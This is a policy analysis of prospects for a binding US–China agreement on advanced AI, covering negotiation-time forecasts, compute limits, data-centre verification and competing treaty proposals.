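Before the meeting, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest but practical step, since any later limits would need tests that both sides accept. The talks did not stop either government from competing. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

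### A crisis too small, or governments unwilling?

The incidents met some of the conditions that preceded quick treaties in earlier crises. As at Chernobyl, investigators identified the source early enough for governments to start writing rules on reporting. But little harm crossed borders. The intrusions reached at least one foreign government's website, though they are not known to have injured anyone.

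AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The UN bodies on AI are advisory, and China is not a member of the Council of Europe. Governments also had no text on AI incidents that they had already worked through together. As far as is known, by late November 2026, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, they had published no draft on AI incidents comparable to the Chernobyl conventions.

The incidents may have been too small to test how governments would respond to a serious AI crisis. If so, Three Mile Island is a better comparison than Chernobyl, because the companies responsible and the authorities able to regulate them were mostly in one country. Other governments had little reason to demand a treaty over a break-in at an American company. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI will recur until one is catastrophic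 enough to make everyone reconsider.

The other reading is that governments, or at least the American one, prefer voluntary measures whatever happens. The size of the incidents can't easily explain why the United States chose a voluntary accord at home, where it needed no other country's consent. OpenAI had publicly asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September, so the government was not simply giving way to the industry. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The accord shows little political will by the test used earlier, because the government did not spend or concede much.

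The autonomous weapons talks also support the second reading. Reports of these weapons in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East had alarmed many governments, and negotiators had a forum and a draft, yet Russia and the United States still resisted binding rules. But they may resist mainly because these are weapons, so their position is weaker evidence about rules for civilian AI. About 100 governments asked for binding measures, so governments in general can't be said to prefer voluntary ones.

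Both readings can be partly right. The American choices in September are fairly good evidence that the US government did not want binding rules at the time. They are much weaker evidence of what it would accept after an AI system had caused a disaster, since Soviet policy on reporting nuclear accidents changed within weeks of Chernobyl.

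## How long would a binding agreement on advanced AI take?

The United States and China would probably need three or four years to sign a binding agreement on advanced AI after both became seriously alarmed. That estimate is based on one forecaster's judgement and the record of past treaties. It assumes the two governments start serious talks, which they may never do.

### A forecast from 2023

The forecaster, writing in 2023, had in mind a demanding agreement that would ban any training run (the long computation that turns data into an AI model) likely to produce powerful AI that its developers could not control. Members would check one another's compliance through records kept on AI chips and inspections of data centres, and would stop selling AI chips to non-members.

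The forecast is that an agreement would be signed about four years after officials and the public become so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures are possible, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years. This applies only if the United States and China negotiate seriously, which the forecaster thought about 40 per cent likely even with that level of worry and advocates pushing hard. That figure combines a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would first agree on what they wanted with a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow.

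On these numbers, an agreement is unlikely to come soon after an alarm. If four years is the midpoint of the range, the chance of a signature is about 20 per cent (half of 40) within four years and about 38 per cent within eight. Both estimates are on the high side, because the forecaster assumed that serious talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, and many have collapsed.

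The forecast started from five reference classes, sets of past agreements that might resemble the new one.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean years | What the clock measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
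| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the safeguards agreement's entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is

*0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 4.5 years*

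The safeguards agreements raise the average a great deal. Under these agreements, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites. The time counted for them includes any time a state waited before it opened talks and the time between signature and entry into force, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the other figures. Without the safeguards agreements, the remaining weights add up to 0.8 and the average falls to 2.66/0.8, or about 3.3 years.

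The safeguards agreements are arguably worth keeping in some form, since they are the only class devoted to inspections, which an AI agreement would also need. But a fair comparison would time them from the first meeting to signature. One of the last two classes is also a subset of the other, and together they account for half the weight. Both come from Simonelli's data, which leave out talks that failed.

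The forecaster then lowered the estimate from 4.5 years to four, mainly because frightened leaders would be in a hurry. The same proportional cut would reduce 3.3 years to about 2.9. Both figures lie well inside the range of two to eight years, so the correction matters less than it may seem.

A later analysis put the chance of having enough time to negotiate such an agreement before it stopped being useful at 40 per cent or more. It used the four-year figure for the length of talks. Its author had first guessed one to two years, because governments might agree in principle and settle the details afterwards, but had no data to support this. The details can take a while even when little is at stake, as they did for the UN's scientific panel on AI.

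Researchers have since concentrated on what an agreement should contain and do not appear to have published a newer forecast of how long the talks would take. It is also debatable whether the forecast period has begun. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for the far-reaching agreement they proposed did not yet exist. Governments have become more worried since the incidents of 2026, but the voluntary accord in Washington falls far short of drastic measures. If the autumn of 2026 counted as the start, the forecast range would run from late 2028 to late 2034.

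After signing, the agreement would still have to take effect. The forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that, within six months, it would be in force or states would mostly be following it anyway. That seems optimistic for a formal treaty, given the median of 2.2 years in the earlier sample and the two-thirds vote required in the US Senate. The forecast is more plausible if the two governments apply the agreement provisionally or make it a political commitment.

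### Four years of AI progress

Four years would be an ordinary length for an arms control negotiation, but AI could change a great deal in that time. One measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would double twelve times in four years. A horizon of one hour when delegates first met would grow to 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work, by the time they signed.

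This is only an illustration. The trend could slow or speed up long before the twelfth doubling. The tests consist largely of programming and similar tasks with a clear right answer, and few are long enough to measure the best systems. A system that fails half the time may be of little use where mistakes are serious. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger, which depends on what the system can do and who controls it.

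A second trend affects the text of a treaty more directly. Most proposals limit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, as developers find better methods. The table shows both trends for talks of different lengths.

| Length of talks | Growth in task horizon, if it doubles every four months | Fall in compute needed for the same ability, at a factor of three a year |
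|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 9 times |
| 4 years | 4,096 times | 81 times |
| 8 years | 17 million times | 6,561 times |

Scher and colleagues suggest banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling at the historical rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations when talks open would need about 1.2 × 10²² four years later. A couple of months later, anyone could train it without being monitored. If negotiators set these limits in the first year and signed in the fourth, the limits would by then be 27 times looser in effect.

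Progress can also jump suddenly, which the average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance during the talks could make the draft limits useless with little warning.

Negotiators could avoid this by leaving the numbers out of the treaty and letting a technical body set them. Many of the recent proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) provide for regular revision, one at least once a year and another as often as every couple of months. Ordinary treaty amendments could not keep up with that, because they may need a new round of ratification, as the 2010 IMF reform did. But governments may bargain hard over who sits on a body that can tighten their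 obligations without asking them again.

### Faster or slower than a nuclear treaty?

An AI agreement would have some advantages over the treaties in the reference classes. The most advanced developers are in two countries, the United States and China. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could therefore do much to limit advanced AI without others, but only until competitors elsewhere caught up.

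Talks between only two parties can still be slow, as with START, which took nine years. China may also insist that American allies able to build advanced AI, such as Britain, accept the same limits. The 2023 forecaster thought the most promising route was for the United States and its allies to settle their position informally and then negotiate a treaty with China. That would add a round of bargaining before the main talks.

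China's interest in an agreement is uncertain too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from the American research organisation RAND on how competition over AI could lead to conflict. In it, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies build the most advanced systems first, and then copy them and put them to better use. In the terms of Fearon's model, a government with that plan loses little by going without an agreement, so it can wait.

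Another advantage is that training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat chips as AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, a scarce physical input that governments can track. The comparison is limited because chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and because others can copy a published model without the chips used to train it.

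Fear could also hurry governments, since it makes going without an agreement seem more dangerous. But officials who take the danger seriously may want to learn which safety measures work before they commit, as the 2023 forecaster acknowledged. Officials also disagree about the danger. Several works in Hatz's review contrast this with 1945, when everyone could see what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. Even so, the Baruch Plan failed the following year, despite the shared alarm.

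AI's military value would slow the talks. A government that expects advanced AI to decide future wars will be reluctant to limit it, or to let a rival inspect its data centres. Fearon, who also contributed to the RAND collection, thinks this expectation is exaggerated. He argues that AI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike or block a nuclear attack, so nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to one another. If leaders believed him, they would have less to lose from an agreement. But Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and they may believe the opposite of what Fearon argues.

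Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. A treaty would therefore need domestic laws to bind the companies. Congress can be slow to pass such laws, as it was after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies can lobby against an agreement, but some might welcome one. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

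Countries that are behind in AI may want a share of its benefits in return for accepting limits, much as the non-nuclear states wanted peaceful nuclear technology. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, points out that they would have trouble holding the leading countries to such a promise. If the gap in wealth and power grew after signature, the leading countries could break it with few consequences. A sceptical government might hold out for its share in advance, which would lengthen the talks.

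The combined effect of these influences is hard to estimate. The small number of leading states and the concentrated supply of chips make agreement easier once both governments want it, but AI's military value and disagreement about the risk make them less likely to want it. The forecast fits this pattern reasonably well, with a 60 per cent chance that serious talks never happen and fairly short talks if they do.

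### Inspecting data centres

Verification could take much of the time. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors might check a limit on AI training. Governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. They would then track every new chip from the factory. Owners would have to keep any large group of chips in a monitored facility. The suggested cut-off is the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

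Running existing models would remain legal, so inspectors inside the facility would need to tell whether the chips were doing that or training a new model. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do part of the inspectors' work and reveal less information, but engineers have not fully developed them yet.

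Scholefield and colleagues rank the methods by feasibility. Customs and financial records come first, then remote sensing, such as satellite images and infrared cameras that detect a data centre's heat, and then inspections. Devices built into the chips are the least ready. Governments can therefore begin with the methods that expose few secrets. But those methods mostly show where the chips are, and verifying a treaty that limits training also requires knowing what the chips are doing.

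Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because better methods would otherwise make up for the missing compute. Research is much harder to check than a building full of chips. They argue that checking it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. That may work in an open society, but it is less clear how foreign inspectors could trust interviews with Chinese scientists, or with Americans who work on secret military projects.

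Baker, who studied nuclear verification, is more hopeful than many others about verifying an AI agreement. He argues that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if they focus on chips and develop the methods and institutions in advance. If engineers start work only when talks begin, verification could easily become the slowest part of the process.

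*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different way to reduce the need for inspectors. Governments would design their AI agents to obey instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. For example, an agent ordered to attack another country's power grid would refuse if the treaty banned such attacks. According to the article, this would make a state's promises more believable and require less intrusive monitoring.

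Under the proposal, the other side would still need to verify that a government had really built its agents this way and had no others. The article also concedes that developers find it difficult to make AI systems reliably obey any constraints. And the proposal deals with what governments do with AI agents they already have, so it would not by itself show whether somebody was secretly training a more powerful model.

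### Three proposals

Researchers have tried to shorten future talks by working out parts of an agreement in advance. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in March 2025. Under it, developers could keep building models above a compute threshold as long as they passed audits by AI safety institutes, public bodies several governments have set up to test AI. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to make sure work on the model stopped.

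The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes much further. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. It would ban training that uses at least a tenth of the compute at which EU law classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

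In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers how a compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft should end, and recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and the conditions would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

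| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No training above a fixed limit, and restrictions on research | A compute limit similar to that in the MIRI draft |
| Who sets the rules later | AI safety institutes | A council that starts with the United States and China, advised by a technical body | Members, on the proposal of a new organisation |
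| Suggested preparation | Security audits, reports from cloud companies, a system for reporting incidents | Draft articles, a staged route to the full agreement, ways to find existing chips | A survey of American and Chinese experts, release conditions from AI companies |
| Left open | The threshold, and what counts as unacceptable | The exact conditions for lifting the limits | The conditions for relaxing the limit |
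| Duration | No end date proposed | Until the danger has passed | Five years, with a possible two more |

The conditional treaty requires the least at the start, so it might be the quickest to negotiate. Governments could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because the institutes would decide that case by case. But the institutes do not yet have tests that could settle this. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes would also have to accept one another's results, since each may be able to examine only its own country's models closely. If a Chinese body cleared a model that its American counterpart thought dangerous, the two governments would then have the argument about AI's dangers that negotiators had avoided.

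The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would probably take the longest to negotiate, because it asks both governments to give up the most. Their draft text could save time later, as the rolling text did in the chemical weapons talks. But governments wrote the rolling text themselves, so it recorded their positions. A draft by outside researchers can supply definitions and expose gaps, but no government has yet bargained over this one.

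Scher and colleagues also describe stages meant to make agreement easier. Governments would start with openness and confidence-building measures and add limits as they became more worried. This resembles a framework convention and carries the same danger that the limits come late. Scher and colleagues try to keep later decisions fast by giving only a few states a say in them.

Finke reverses the order used for the ozone layer, where the limits came later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and settle the conditions for lifting them later. This keeps a difficult question out of the first talks, and Bearce and colleagues' results suggest that the end date should make the remaining terms easier to accept.

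If a successor to the five-year agreement also took four years to negotiate, the members would have to start work on it a year after the first agreement began. Any member that preferred no limits could hold out until the term ended. Finke also warns that companies might spend the last years of the term preparing for a burst of development after it expired.

The four months' notice for withdrawal is short compared with the time it would take to replace the agreement. Finke chose four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

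### Is arms control the wrong tool?

Contributors to the RAND collection broadly agree, its editors write, that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Vaynman and Volpe argue this in detail in the collection. As in their earlier work, they put AI in the "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and inspections reveal too much.

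One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because governments might pay more for approved products and shut other products out of their markets. A small group could probably agree on such standards sooner than a large conference could agree on a ban.

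Supporters of compute limits can answer that they do not need to tell civilian from military AI. A cap on training limits the number of operations, whatever the model is for, so an inspector only has to know how much computing took place. This is a good reply to the point about civilian and military uses, but it doesn't help with secrecy, since somebody still has to watch the chips. The cartel would make military systems easier to recognise, but it would not limit civilian ones, which could also escape their developers' control or help a terrorist make a weapon.

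Sarah Kreps raises a different objection in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before such AI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. An agreement that slowed development would prolong that period. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that moving fast is dangerous because companies and countries in a race neglect safety and security. An agreement could reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps if it required members to show one another what they were building.

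Other critics accept that a treaty might help but think one is not feasible for now. Scholefield and colleagues discuss several who point to rivalry between the great powers and slow negotiation and ratification. These critics would rather strengthen existing summits, standards bodies and UN initiatives. The record up to November 2026 mostly supports their view of what governments will accept, but gives less support to the hope that voluntary steps will lead to binding ones.

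### The risk of fixing bad rules

A hurried treaty might also limit the wrong thing. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and proposals for the threshold above which rules should apply range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Some newer models improve by using more compute when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan relies heavily on current methods of building AI. If another method needed far fewer chips, members would bear the burden of the limits without getting much protection.

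Rules can also favour whoever is ahead when they are written. One study, reported by Hatz, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. China could see a training freeze the same way while American models are ahead. The United States might worry instead that it would give up its lead while China remained free to cheat.

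An end date, regular revision and a right to withdraw all reduce the damage that bad rules can do, but they also make good rules easier to escape. Finke's comparison shows how hard it is to avoid both problems. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability, because everyone can tell when it expires, but low on accuracy, because the danger may not have passed by then. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate test, but governments could argue for years about whether they had made enough.

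Scher and colleagues reply that waiting for better rules also has risks. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Chips will spread to more places, and states may build secret data centres. If this is right, an AI agreement will become harder to verify over time, unlike missile limits, which satellites made easier to verify. Governments could test part of this claim now by holding trial inspections of data centres, even before they agree on any limit.
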